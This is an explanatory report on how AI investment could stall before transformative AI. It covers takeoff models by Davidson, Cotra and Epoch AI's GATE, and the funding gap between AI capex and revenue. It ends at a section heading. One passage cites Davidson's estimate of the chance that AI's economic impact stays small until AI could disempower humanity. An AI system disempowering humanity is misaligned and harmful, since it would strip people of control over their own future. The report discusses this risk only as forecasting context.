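# Investment stalls before AI becomes transformative: causes, delays and their place in takeoff models

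## What an investment stall is

An investment stall is a period of a year or more in which spending on artificial intelligence (AI) stops growing, or grows far below its trend, because expected returns disappoint. The possibility matters because technology companies have been spending well ahead of what AI earns. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes the AI developer xAI) plan up to $828 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which here are mostly data centres, their chips and their power supply. Much of this spending is a bet on what AI will earn later, and the people financing it can change their minds.

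### Takeoff, transformative AI and effective compute

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an essay on a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how long takeoff would last. It defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them. The author gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 50% that it takes less than three years, and 80% that it takes less than ten years, but warns that these figures are not robust.

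The milestones describe what AI systems could do, which the essay treats separately from how fast businesses put them to use. If the systems are safe to deploy, the author expects actual use to take more like ten years to go from 20% of tasks to over 95%. This gap between capability and use is awkward for anyone financing the build-out, since customers pay for systems they use.

Effective compute is physical computing power ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Training a model on four times as much hardware, with algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result, raises effective compute twelvefold. The essay's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as 20% automation.

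AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and from chips that deliver more computation per dollar, but the rest depends on spending. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The takeoff essay cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which is a factor of about 1.3 a year. A developer with a flat budget therefore gets 1.3 times as much computation each year, and the remaining factor of 3.8 has to come from elsewhere. Some of it can come from training for longer or from giving training a larger share of the chips that already exist, but both have limits, and after that the developer has to spend more. The hardware estimate is a few years old, but even if computation per dollar doubled every year, a factor of 2.5 would remain.

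Costs have grown accordingly. The safety report estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that a next-generation run will cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

### From revenue to capabilities and back

The whole subject hangs on one chain, which closes into a loop:

revenue and expectations → funding → capital expenditure → compute stock → experiments and training runs → capabilities → revenue

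Revenue is what customers pay for AI now, and expectations are what investors think customers will pay later. Together they determine how much funding is available from the profits of other businesses, new shares or lenders. At the moment, much of that funding depends on expectations. Funding pays for capex, which adds to the compute stock, the total computing power in service at a given time. Companies use that stock to serve customers, run experiments and train new models. If all goes well, the new models can do more, more people pay for them, and investors are confident about the next round.

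An investment stall can slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need compute to run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress. If the model is right, a cut in compute holds back both factors of effective compute. The model also rules out a software-only loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms fast enough to sustain acceleration without more hardware, so someone who expects such a loop will not accept the conclusion. A commenter on Todd's newsletter on AI adds that a burst bubble would probably mean fewer people joining the field, which would also slow algorithmic progress.

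*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the same loop from the investors' side. Investors put in money, see how the resulting products sell, then decide whether to put in more. The lead time is the time between a decision to invest in computing power and the deployment of a model that uses it, and it gets longer as projects get bigger. An investor who insists on seeing results before funding the next step therefore has to wait longer at every step, and compute growth slows even if no investor loses confidence.

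### Three degrees of stall

Stalls vary in severity. Suppose a hypothetical industry spends 100 in Year 1 and is raising its spending by 50% a year when something disappoints investors after Year 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stall: 50% growth continues | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
| Growth slows to 10% | 100 | 150 | 165 | 182 | 200 |
| Spending stays flat | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
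| Spending falls by 30%, then stays there | 100 | 150 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

The bottom row shows a spending reversal, the severe form of a stall, which everybody would call a crash. In Year 5, the industry that crashed spends 401 less than it would have on trend. The industry whose growth only slowed spends 306 less, about three quarters of that shortfall, even though its spending hits a new record every year. Rising spending is therefore little reassurance when a technology has depended on exponential growth in its inputs.

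Current forecasts fall close to these lines. J.P. Morgan expects AI capex of nearly $1.4 trillion in 2027, almost double the 2026 level. CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* reports that the bank expects growth to slow materially from 2028, while *Moody's* (2026), in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that it expects spending to level off. One wording puts 2028 in the second row of the table and the other in the third. Under either wording, whether this would be an investment stall depends on the reason for it.

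### Prices, budgets, computing power and capabilities

People use "the bubble bursts" to describe at least four separate events: share prices fall, companies cut their budgets, computing power falls, and AI capabilities improve more slowly. Any of these can happen without the next.

Meta's shares dropped nearly 7% after the company raised its planned capex for the year to between $135 billion and $145 billion, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off*. The higher budget caused the drop. The same happened more broadly in the autumn 2026 sell-off, when the Nasdaq-100 briefly stood 20% below its October record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had just spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in one quarter, more than double the figure a year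 earlier, according to calculations from company filings in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

Share prices still have some relevance, because outside investors' confidence matters when companies can't fund their spending from operations alone. Those five companies together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated in the quarter, and only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. In a November survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a capex cut within six months. PYMNTS also asked 180 technology executives at large American companies about their own AI budgets, and none planned to reduce them, though it asked between May and July, before the sell-off.

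Even if budgets are cut, computing power need not fall, because the stock depends on both what companies add and what they retire. Suppose that in the invented industry a unit of money always buys one unit of computing power, machines last four years, and spending falls by 30% in Year 3. The industry still adds 105 units that year, and it retires the 44 units it bought four years earlier. The compute stock therefore grows by 17%, compared with 50% before the cut.

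A LessWrong commenter guesses in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* that, without a bust, the compute for models might reach 200 to 400 times today's deployed level by 2031. A bust might reduce that by up to a factor of three, to roughly 70 to 130 times today's level. If this guess is right, computing power could keep growing even through a large bust.

A company's spending can also grow faster than the computing power it buys if servers become more expensive. Shepherd (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* that rising memory prices are pushing up the cost of AI servers.

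Capabilities are tied even more loosely to investment. If the compute stock shrinks, developers still have the models they have already trained, and they can move machines from serving customers to research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that after a sharp cut in investment, gains would depend more on algorithms. Developers can also get stuck when they have all the compute they want, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) rates compute as necessary but not sufficient for capability. It reads capital investment as a sign of what the industry believes about near-term progress, but cautions that markets can be irrational and can underinvest as well as overinvest. A crash in share prices therefore shows that beliefs changed, and any change in the technology has to be checked separately.

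### Slowdowns with other causes

AI progress can slow for reasons other than disappointed investors, a distinction that predates the current boom. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the computing power behind leading models rose 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020. It argued that such growth could not last, listing the expense of training and the limited supply of AI chips as separate reasons, and thought the slowdown might already have begun. The 2026 safety report gives growth of fivefold a year, which suggests that it had not.

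Investment can stall because disappointing returns reduce funding, or because physical shortages prevent companies from turning available funding into working data centres quickly enough. The Italian outlet Key4biz reports in *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* that the credit rating agency Moody's expects no fall in demand for computing power in 2027, but expects American construction to be slower and more expensive than planned. Buyers have reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. A grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe.

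Thoelcke (2026) notes in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that analysts have been trimming their spending forecasts while companies that rent out AI chips describe customers lined up for years. Such a queue suggests a shortage, since an investment stall would probably leave machines idle and lower rental prices. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company can have a long queue of customers and still be charging too little to make a profit.

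Legal restrictions, like shortages, can break the chain between capex and the compute stock. After the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, UBS analysts estimated that pauses on construction could put at risk around 30% of the new data-centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

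A pause for safety also differs from an investment stall, because the developer has the money and the machines but decides not to train, or not to release, so capabilities slow while the compute stock keeps growing. Even talk of slowing down can move markets. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI and chip stocks sold off worldwide in September 2026 after Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development, and that chip stocks recovered within about a week.

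An investment stall occurs when a company could buy more chips, power and building permits at the going price but declines because it doubts they would pay off. It is not an investment stall if the company wanted to buy them and could not, or if it could have trained a model but chose not to for safety reasons.

Real cases will be messier than the test. Shortages raise the cost of each unit of computing power and so lower the return on it, which is how a shortage turns into a stall. Fear of new laws pushes down share prices and makes it harder for the weaker builders to borrow. The Los Angeles Times' *AI stock selloffs fuel fears Big Tech's best quarters are over* (2026) combines both kinds of worry in one sentence, saying that companies have yet to prove they have enough customers and have also spoken of a need to slow down for safety.

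### The question

The takeoff essay estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could readily add about $10 trillion a year to the world's output. Next to that, even a trillion dollars a year of capex looks affordable. But before then, much weaker systems have to earn enough, or look promising enough, to sustain the spending needed to reach transformative AI.

If that does not happen, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment in scaling, which would put a potential ceiling on capabilities. The ceiling might be temporary, delaying takeoff by a few months or by many years, and the takeoff that followed might be slower or faster than investors had expected. Most takeoff models are of little help here because they do not allow spending to fall.

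## How takeoff models set spending, and why few let it fall

Modellers usually set spending in a takeoff model either by fixing its path in advance or by having a single, perfectly rational planner run the whole world economy. Hardly any include investors who see the revenue and decide what to do next. Both of the usual methods mostly determine, before anyone runs the model, whether an investment stall can happen in it.

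### Spending on a schedule

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report (2020), which later modellers built on, estimates when somebody could first afford to train transformative AI. Cotra used biology to get a rough range for how much computation the training would take. She then assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at a steady pace while the budget for the largest training run grew. The forecast date is when that budget first covers the cost of the training.

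Under the budget rule in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of American GDP, then grows by 3% a year. In his shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, he puts the ceiling at about $200 billion.

Spending growth drops to 3% in the model because the budget has reached its ceiling and then rises with the economy. On a chart, this would look like a severe investment stall, though it doesn't represent a loss of faith in AI. A user who distrusts the schedule can assume a longer doubling time, but this produces a slower climb rather than a boom followed by a bust.

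The schedule has held up reasonably well so far for a forecast from 2020. Davidson reads it as implying that the largest run in 2030 will cost about $4 billion. Working backwards at Cotra's doubling time gives about $1.3 billion for 2026, compared with the safety report's figure of $500 million for a current run. This comparison doesn't test whether the schedule is right to leave out a fall in spending, because spending has not fallen yet.

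The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also supplies its models with a projected compute path. The project relates capability to revenue, but because the compute path is fixed in advance, revenue cannot change it. Such a model includes a stall only if someone builds one into the path.

### Spending after wake-up

Davidson wanted a more responsive approach, so he splits spending on the largest training run into two factors, global spending on chips and the share of the world's chips used in that run. Both grow faster after wake-up, the point at which AI's economic value makes investors raise spending sharply.

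Davidson's best guess is that wake-up comes when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* equates with about $3 trillion a year of economic impact. The governments of powerful countries, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries all have to wake up. Davidson expects this to happen at the very latest when AI actually produces such sums, and probably much earlier, because impressive demonstrations will show what is coming. He expects investment to then grow as quickly as possible until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

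| Yearly growth in | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital in hardware research | about 4% | about 17% |
| Labour in software research | about 20% | 25% |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | rises until about 2030, then holds steady | 72% to 110%, until it hits a cap |

The bottom row shows a range because Davidson's own documents give different figures. The summary gives a tripling every year but calls this a growth rate of 72%, while the full report gives 75% in one place and 110% in another. These are continuous rates, so 110% is a tripling and 72% is only a doubling. Davidson uses the lower figure in his totals.

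In Davidson's model, world spending on chips grows by about 22% a year after wake-up, doubling roughly every three years. He assumes that willingness to pay will no longer be the limit, so he bases the estimate on how fast the world can expand production when it is really trying. He looked at the revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC (14% to 29% growth), munitions production in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45%) and the time it takes to build a chip factory (equivalent to 14% to 35%). He took a rough range from each and averaged the midpoints. He calls the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

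All of these are cases of expansion under heavy demand. That fits the question Davidson asked, but it means the evidence covers only growth. The same analogies could have supplied a rate of decline. Munitions production collapsed when the war ended. For hardware research, Davidson looked partly at American defence and space research after the war, and the space budget shrank after the Apollo programme peaked.

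The spending rule strongly affects growth early on. Excluding AI's own help with research, the effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year right after wake-up, and spending supplies a factor of about 2.6. Davidson thinks a single run could realistically use at most about 10% of the world's computing power. Once the largest run reaches that limit, growth in its effective compute slows to a factor of about 2.5 a year, of which spending supplies a factor of only 1.25.

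With the same assumptions as Cotra about how hard AI is to train, Davidson gets a median date of 2043 for full automation of cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than her median for transformative AI. He attributes about six of those years to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending.

Spending doesn't fall under the growth rates that Davidson publishes, because none of them is negative. The caps, such as about 1% of world GDP for the largest run, stop spending from outgrowing the economy but don't push it down, and the economy itself grows faster as AI automates more of it. Users of the online version can enter their own values, for example to make spending rise more slowly. The rates change at wake-up and at the caps, but never in response to investors' financial results, and wake-up is permanent.

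The takeoff essay lists reasons why AI progress might be slower by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks, but investors losing faith is not one of them. The share of chips used in one training run can't rise forever, hardware may approach its physical limits, new researchers take years to become useful, the chip supply chain is hard to expand, and people may slow down deliberately because of the risks.

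The trigger also responds oddly when full automation becomes harder. If a user makes the hardest tasks a thousand times harder to automate than Davidson thinks, but leaves the requirement for automating 20% of tasks unchanged, wake-up arrives about 2.5 years sooner. This happens because the model spaces out the requirements for easy tasks in proportion to the gap between 20% and full automation, so a wider gap reduces the computation needed for 5% automation by a factor of about twelve. Real investors would probably wake up later if full automation were further away.

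Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's report argues for longer timelines. In the model, a longer timeline can simply mean that wake-up comes in a later year, with spending growing at its earlier rate until then. In practice, someone has to finance the extra years, and the funding could stop in any of them. Longer timelines therefore make an investment stall more likely, a link the model can't represent.

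Investment has also risen sharply before the model's trigger was reached. When Davidson wrote, he estimated investment in AI hardware and software at tens of billions of dollars a year, and the AI chip market at about $20 billion. Five companies now plan up to $828 billion of capital expenditure in a single year, though AI earns nowhere near $3 trillion. Davidson allowed for this, since he expected demonstrations to persuade people to invest before the revenue arrived. But it weakens the case for assuming that spending only goes up, because investors who have seen only an impressive demonstration are more likely to change their minds than those who have seen $3 trillion a year of value.

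### A planner who owns everything

Epoch AI took a different approach with the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), contains no spending schedule and no wake-up. Instead, an imaginary planner controls the world economy and each year divides its output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner chooses the whole path at once, to maximise

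∫ e^(−(β − g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person at time t, β measures impatience, g is population growth, and η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner wants people to consume as much as possible over all future time, but gives less weight to later years and values an extra meal more for the poor than for the rich. Investing in AI is worthwhile whenever giving up consumption now leads to enough consumption later.

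In Epoch AI's GATE model, the planner should immediately spend an implausibly large amount on AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025 alone, or 24% of world output. The model's launch post, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), gives nearly $20 trillion a year with the default settings and calls this prediction unrealistic.

The world pays its workers around $50 trillion a year. If AI can eventually do all of that work, getting there a year earlier is worth on the order of tens of trillions of dollars, so a planner will spend a great deal to speed it up. The planner invests even though AI earns almost nothing at first, because the planner knows how valuable it will become.

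This happens even though GATE makes hardware cost more when it is bought in a rush, because chip factories and supply chains take time to expand. The paper sets this penalty with an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years. If the hardware added each year equals a share x of the existing stock, its average cost is ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1)/(8x) times the price without the penalty.

| New hardware each year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost, as a multiple of the plain price |
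|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% (only replaces what wears out) | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% (the stock roughly doubles each year) | 10 |

If the compute stock were worth $500 billion, before any premium for building quickly, spending $10 trillion on hardware in one year would add only about $640 billion worth of machines. The rest would go to that premium. The planner's willingness to waste money on this scale shows how large the eventual payoff is.

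Adjustment costs of this kind spread spending out, because adding half the stock in each of two years costs far less than adding all of it in one. So the planner not only has no reason to panic, but also has a reason to avoid stopping and starting.

GATE technically allows spending to fall, since it only requires that investment never go below zero. A planner who learned that AI was a dead end would stop buying chips. In an optional component, the planner is uncertain how far automation can go and starts with several possible curves linking compute to automation. The curves agree at first, then all but one flatten out before AI can do everything. As AI automates more tasks, the planner rules out the curves that prove wrong.

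In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner gives a 50% chance that AI never gets beyond 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can reach 100%. They also cut the returns that the planner sees from research to a tenth, because companies rarely capture the full value of their discoveries. Together, the two changes lowered initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Most of that drop came from the doubt about how many tasks AI can do, since the lower returns barely changed investment on their own.

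In the model, 50/50 uncertainty about where AI tops out removes more than a third of the spending, even without debt, panic or quarterly earnings calls. This suggests that spending should also fall a lot if investors start out confident and something makes them this uncertain halfway through the build-out.

GATE can't show that case, because it requires the true curve to be the one that reaches full automation. The planner never rules out the true curve, so its confidence in that curve can only stay the same or rise. In the example, confidence stays at 50% until automation passes 30% of tasks, then jumps to 100%. GATE mentions that disappointments could also reshape investment, but none occurs in the simulation. With these settings, the component produces a cautious start followed by good news, which is much closer to Davidson's wake-up than to an investment stall.

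Even a planner who could receive bad news about the technology would still never face a shortage of money. Suppose, by contrast, a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, expecting to earn $4 billion a year from it and having to repay the loan after three years, but it earns only $2 billion a year. The data centre may still be worth finishing, and AI may still be on track to transform the economy, but the company stops building because the loan is due and the lender doesn't want to extend it.

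GATE can't produce a funding crisis, because that requires at least two parties who can come to disagree, one with the money and one with the project, and GATE has only a single planner. The planner already owns everything the world produces, so it has no loan to renew, no share price, and nobody to pay back if revenue is late. According to the paper, the model has no interest rates or prices.

The same feature limits what we can infer about a bubble from the $25 trillion figure. Potlogea and Ho argue that if the result is even close to right, today's AI investment is too cautious rather than excessive. They treat it as at least some evidence that the world is underinvesting, to be weighed against the harms AI might do. But the planner counts all of AI's benefits, while an investor counts only those that return as revenue, so AI can be worth trillions to the public and still ruin its investors.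 The component for uncaptured research benefits doesn't fix this, because it reduces only the returns to research, and the planner still counts the full value of everything the computers produce.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons why nobody is investing $25 trillion. Developers may capture only a small part of the benefits, investors may fear regulation or special taxes, physical work may be expensive to automate, and people dislike ambiguity and expect the future to resemble the present. Potlogea and Ho also accept that investors may see something the model lacks, and say they can't identify the main cause. They don't mention that companies have to raise the money from someone, which seems like a strong candidate.

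In a review that Epoch AI published alongside the model, the economist Ben Golub notes that the paper doesn't offer its planner's solution as a forecast of what markets will do, because it contains no markets for research. Economists can sometimes treat such solutions as forecasts. He wanted the modellers to add gaps between what the planner would do and what real investors have reason to do, and thought these could have large effects on timelines. The gaps can also raise spending, since companies in a market where the winner takes nearly everything may overinvest early to secure a claim on later profits. That would leave a lot of spending to cut once it becomes clear which companies lost.

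GATE's users can approximate a stall by taxing hardware, capping the size of training runs or making the planner less patient. Each slows the build-out, but the user has to impose it, because nothing that happens inside the model can cause a slowdown. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the outputs depend on the assumptions, are not its forecasts, and are more useful for general patterns than for numbers.

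### Do the dips average out?

Modellers may leave reversals out because long trends already include them. Chip sales have had many bad years, and a growth rate measured over decades averages over all of them. This is an inference, since none of the modellers gives this reason, though Davidson does say he is only trying to roughly estimate the overall rate of investment growth.

How much a forecast loses by leaving out a dip in spending depends on when the dip comes. In the later phase of Davidson's model, spending grows by 22% a year. If it froze for three years, the largest training run would end up with about half the budget it would otherwise have had. At the pace of that phase, with software and hardware still improving, the smaller budget would delay progress by about nine months, which is a small error in a forecast that spans decades.

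If the freeze comes right after wake-up, when spending would have grown 2.6-fold in a year, one lost year removes more growth than three lost years do later. Davidson's median takeoff also lasts only about three years, so a dip of ordinary length could cover the whole period, leaving no other years to average it with.

For a trend to average out a dip, spending must also catch up afterwards. If it only returns to its old growth rate, it stays permanently below its old path. The trend must also cover a period that includes dips, as several decades of chip sales do but the recent surge in AI spending does not.

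### Is there too little to go on?

A model in which spending can fall has to specify what investors believe, who lends to whom, and what makes them stop. There have been few such falls to learn from, and none involved AI at anything like this scale. Davidson writes that either reinvested revenue or outside investors could pay for the growth after wake-up, and that he models neither in detail. The GATE paper says it uses a planner to avoid potentially arbitrary assumptions about markets and to keep the computation manageable. The lack of data on crashes may also have deterred the modellers, but this is an inference.

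It justifies leaving a detailed financial sector out of the model, but it is a weak reason to set the chance of a reversal to zero. Zero is also a guess, and probably a worse one than most of the alternatives. Davidson estimated chip production in the 2030s partly from wartime munitions production, and assuming a 5% chance each year that spending falls by 30% would not be unreasonable by comparison.

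A crude version of a spending reversal would not be hard to add, either. Davidson already runs his model many times with different values for the inputs he is unsure about, and reports the spread of results. The yearly chance of a reversal and its size could be two more such inputs. Potlogea and Ho needed only two numbers to represent their planner's doubts about automation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker have already put compute slowdowns into a forecast, and Epoch AI's work on lead times includes investors who pay in stages.

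### As fast as possible

Some forecasts estimate how soon transformative AI could arrive if the world moved as fast as technology allows, an assumption that rules out an investment stall. Davidson says that after wake-up he is asking how quickly the world can get past production bottlenecks, rather than how quickly people will choose to spend. GATE's planner is a similar benchmark, since the paper describes it as showing what could happen with minimal market friction.

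Anyone preparing for dangerous AI wants to know how soon it could arrive, and a model that assumes generous funding is the right tool for finding out. But its results can mislead when they are presented without that assumption. Davidson presents his probabilities for how long takeoff will last as his overall view, conditional only on full automation arriving by 2100, rather than as a limit on how fast takeoff could be. He reached them by adjusting the simulation's results by eye, and the two limitations he mentions in particular are sudden jumps in progress and delays in training and deploying AI, rather than funding.

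The GATE paper is also a little ambiguous about how to read the planner's path. It calls the path a benchmark, but says it may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive. Competition wouldn't be enough to make the forecast reasonable, because companies can compete fiercely while all depending on the same nervous lenders.

### After AI already pays

The best reason for leaving reversals out is that takeoff begins when AI is already extremely valuable. Davidson states this one clearly. He assumes that wake-up has happened by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks, and although he concedes that this need not be true, he considers it very likely. On his naive calculation, automating that much work would add around $20 trillion a year to the economy. It is hard to imagine investors walking away from that. (GATE can't use this defence, because its planner spends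 the trillions before AI earns them.)

Models can mostly leave out falls in spending when estimating how long takeoff lasts. Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If spending collapses before then and later recovers, takeoff in his model starts later but need not last longer.

It doesn't work at all for dates, because the same model produces the 2043 median, and that date depends on all the years before 20%, including those before 6%. On Davidson's assumptions, spending on the largest run grows about 400-fold between 2022 and 2030, yet he says AI may or may not be adding $3 trillion a year by 2030. The model therefore relies on uninterrupted growth in the years when investors have seen the smallest returns.

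Even after AI passes the 6% threshold, the money may not arrive on time, because use lags behind capability. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI's economic impact stays below $3 trillion a year until AI could disempower humanity. The causes he lists include very fast progress, slow adoption, and laboratories that would rather improve their systems than sell them. In that case, investors would not see the sum that corresponds to wake-up in time for it to matter, and they would have to keep paying for the whole build-out without having seen it. He does expect laboratories to put some effort into easy commercial uses, to make money and attract more investment.

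## The gap between what AI costs and what it earns

The funding gap is the part of AI spending that AI revenue doesn't cover, so the money has to come from a company's older businesses, shareholders or lenders. Measuring it takes some care because a company can earn a good return on everything it builds and still run short of cash every year, and because two companies' revenue can include the same customer payment.

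### What a data centre has to earn

Anyone who builds a data centre needs the money back before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, plus a return for having tied it up. If an asset costs I, lasts n years, and the owner wants a yearly return of r, then each year it has to bring in

I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

after operating costs such as electricity, repairs and staff. Banks use the same formula to set the instalments on a mortgage. The required revenue is this amount plus the operating costs.

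Suppose $60 of every $100 invested goes to chips that last 5 years and $40 to buildings and power supply that last 15, and the owner wants a 10% annual return. After operating costs, the chips have to bring in $15.83 a year and the rest $5.26, or about $21 in total. If operating costs take 40% of revenue, customers have to pay about $35 a year.

If every $100 of capex has to bring in $21 a year after operating costs, the five companies that plan up to $828 billion of capex in 2026 need about $175 billion a year from it. That requires $291 billion of annual revenue if operating costs again take 40%. This slightly overstates what AI has to earn, because some of the money goes on things like warehouses. But it also covers only one year's purchases, and machines bought in other years have to earn a return too.

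The result is very sensitive to how long the chips last.

| Life of the chips | Needed each year per $100, after operating costs | Needed each year on $828 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $29.4 | $243 billion |
| 4 years | $24.2 | $200 billion |
| 5 years | $21.1 | $175 billion |
| 7 years | $17.6 | $146 billion |

If better chips make the old ones worthless after three years instead of five, the owner needs to earn 39% more per year. If the finished data centre sits idle for its first year while the chips age, the $21 rises to about $27.

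The example may understate the income owners need. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, which raises the required income to about $24 if the equipment lasts five years and $35 if it lasts three. The formula also assumes equal income every year, but chips usually rent for less as they age, so the early years have to bring in more than the average.

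### How growth creates a gap

Suppose AI revenue always matches AI spending, but L years later. If spending is multiplied by g every year, revenue covers g^(−L) of current spending. If spending grows 77% a year, revenue covers 56% of it with a one-year delay and 32% with a two-year delay. That growth rate is realistic, since Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

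In the table below, spending grows at this rate until Year 3 and then stops growing.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 177 | 313 | 313 | 313 |
| Revenue, one year late | 56 | 100 | 177 | 313 | 313 |
| Gap | 44 | 77 | 136 | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue, two years late | 32 | 56 | 100 | 177 | 313 |
| Gap | 68 | 121 | 213 | 136 | 0 |

The gap between spending and revenue triples in two years even though every investment pays off on schedule. Once spending stops growing, revenue catches up and the gap disappears.

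Revenue that matches spending is a crude measure of success, but the required-return formula gives a similar result. The calculation here keeps the same mix of chips and buildings as before and assumes that every data centre earns exactly its required 10% return from the year it is built. An owner whose spending has long grown by a factor of 1.77 a year then collects about $46, after operating costs, for every $100 it spends. It has to get the other $54 elsewhere, even though every project has earned its required return. If it freezes spending at $100, its income rises to $66 the next year, then $84, then $100, and after that it has cash left over.

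Investors can't tell from a funding gap alone whether they are losing money. They would need to know how much each year's machines earn over their lifetimes, and it's too early to know that for most machines now in service.

Developers of AI models have the same problem with training. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a simplified example in February 2026. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training the model's successor, which leaves it $7 billion short. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. If the successor also cost $1 billion to train, the company would make $2 billion a year.

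A stall can therefore make developers profitable. Patel objected that a developer that stopped training would be profitable for about two months, until it no longer had the best model. That seems right for a company that stops alone, but if funding runs out across the industry, rivals' next models will be late too, so customers will have less reason to leave.

Revenue can catch up with costs after a spending cut only if the delayed revenue arrives. If companies cut spending because customers have stopped buying, the gap narrows only by as much as they can cut, and developers that have already signed contracts for future computing power can't cut quickly.

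### Cash at the cloud companies

The big cloud companies can no longer pay for the build-out entirely from the cash their businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together generated a record $542.9 billion in cash from operations and spent $556.9 billion on capex (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). Their free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $14 billion, down from $143.5 billion a year earlier. It was the first time capex had exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

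Most of the deterioration is recent. If this count is comparable with the $31.8 billion shortfall that PYMNTS found for the latest quarter, the five still had a surplus of about $18 billion at the end of June.

| July to September 2026 | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex planned for the year | Cloud revenue, and growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion | $46.0 billion, 39% |
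| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | $30.7 billion, 103% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion | $33.2 billion, 48% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | sells little or no cloud computing |

Most of these numbers come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese roundup of the results. The plans come from Fitzgerald, and Amazon's capex comes from Murugaboopathy. The underlying figures are from the companies' own quarterly results, which don't normally get a full audit. Companies define the measures differently. Microsoft's capex, for instance, includes equipment it acquires through finance leases. Newspapers also use different definitions, which is probably why Singh, in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*, gives Amazon's deficit as nearly $35 billion.

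One-off events also distort a single quarter's figures. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell to other companies. Without the fine, its free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion. Microsoft's surplus was inflated because outside suppliers delivered some data-centre capacity late, so it spent about $5 billion less than planned. Microsoft also cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because of these delays, which reflect a shortage of supply rather than a loss of confidence in AI.

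Free cash flow is a poor measure of the AI funding gap because the $542.9 billion includes money from advertising, shopping, office software and everything else these companies sell. The five would still have had most of that cash if AI had earned nothing. Their older businesses covered nearly all of the gap, and the minus $14 billion is the remainder.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic take in

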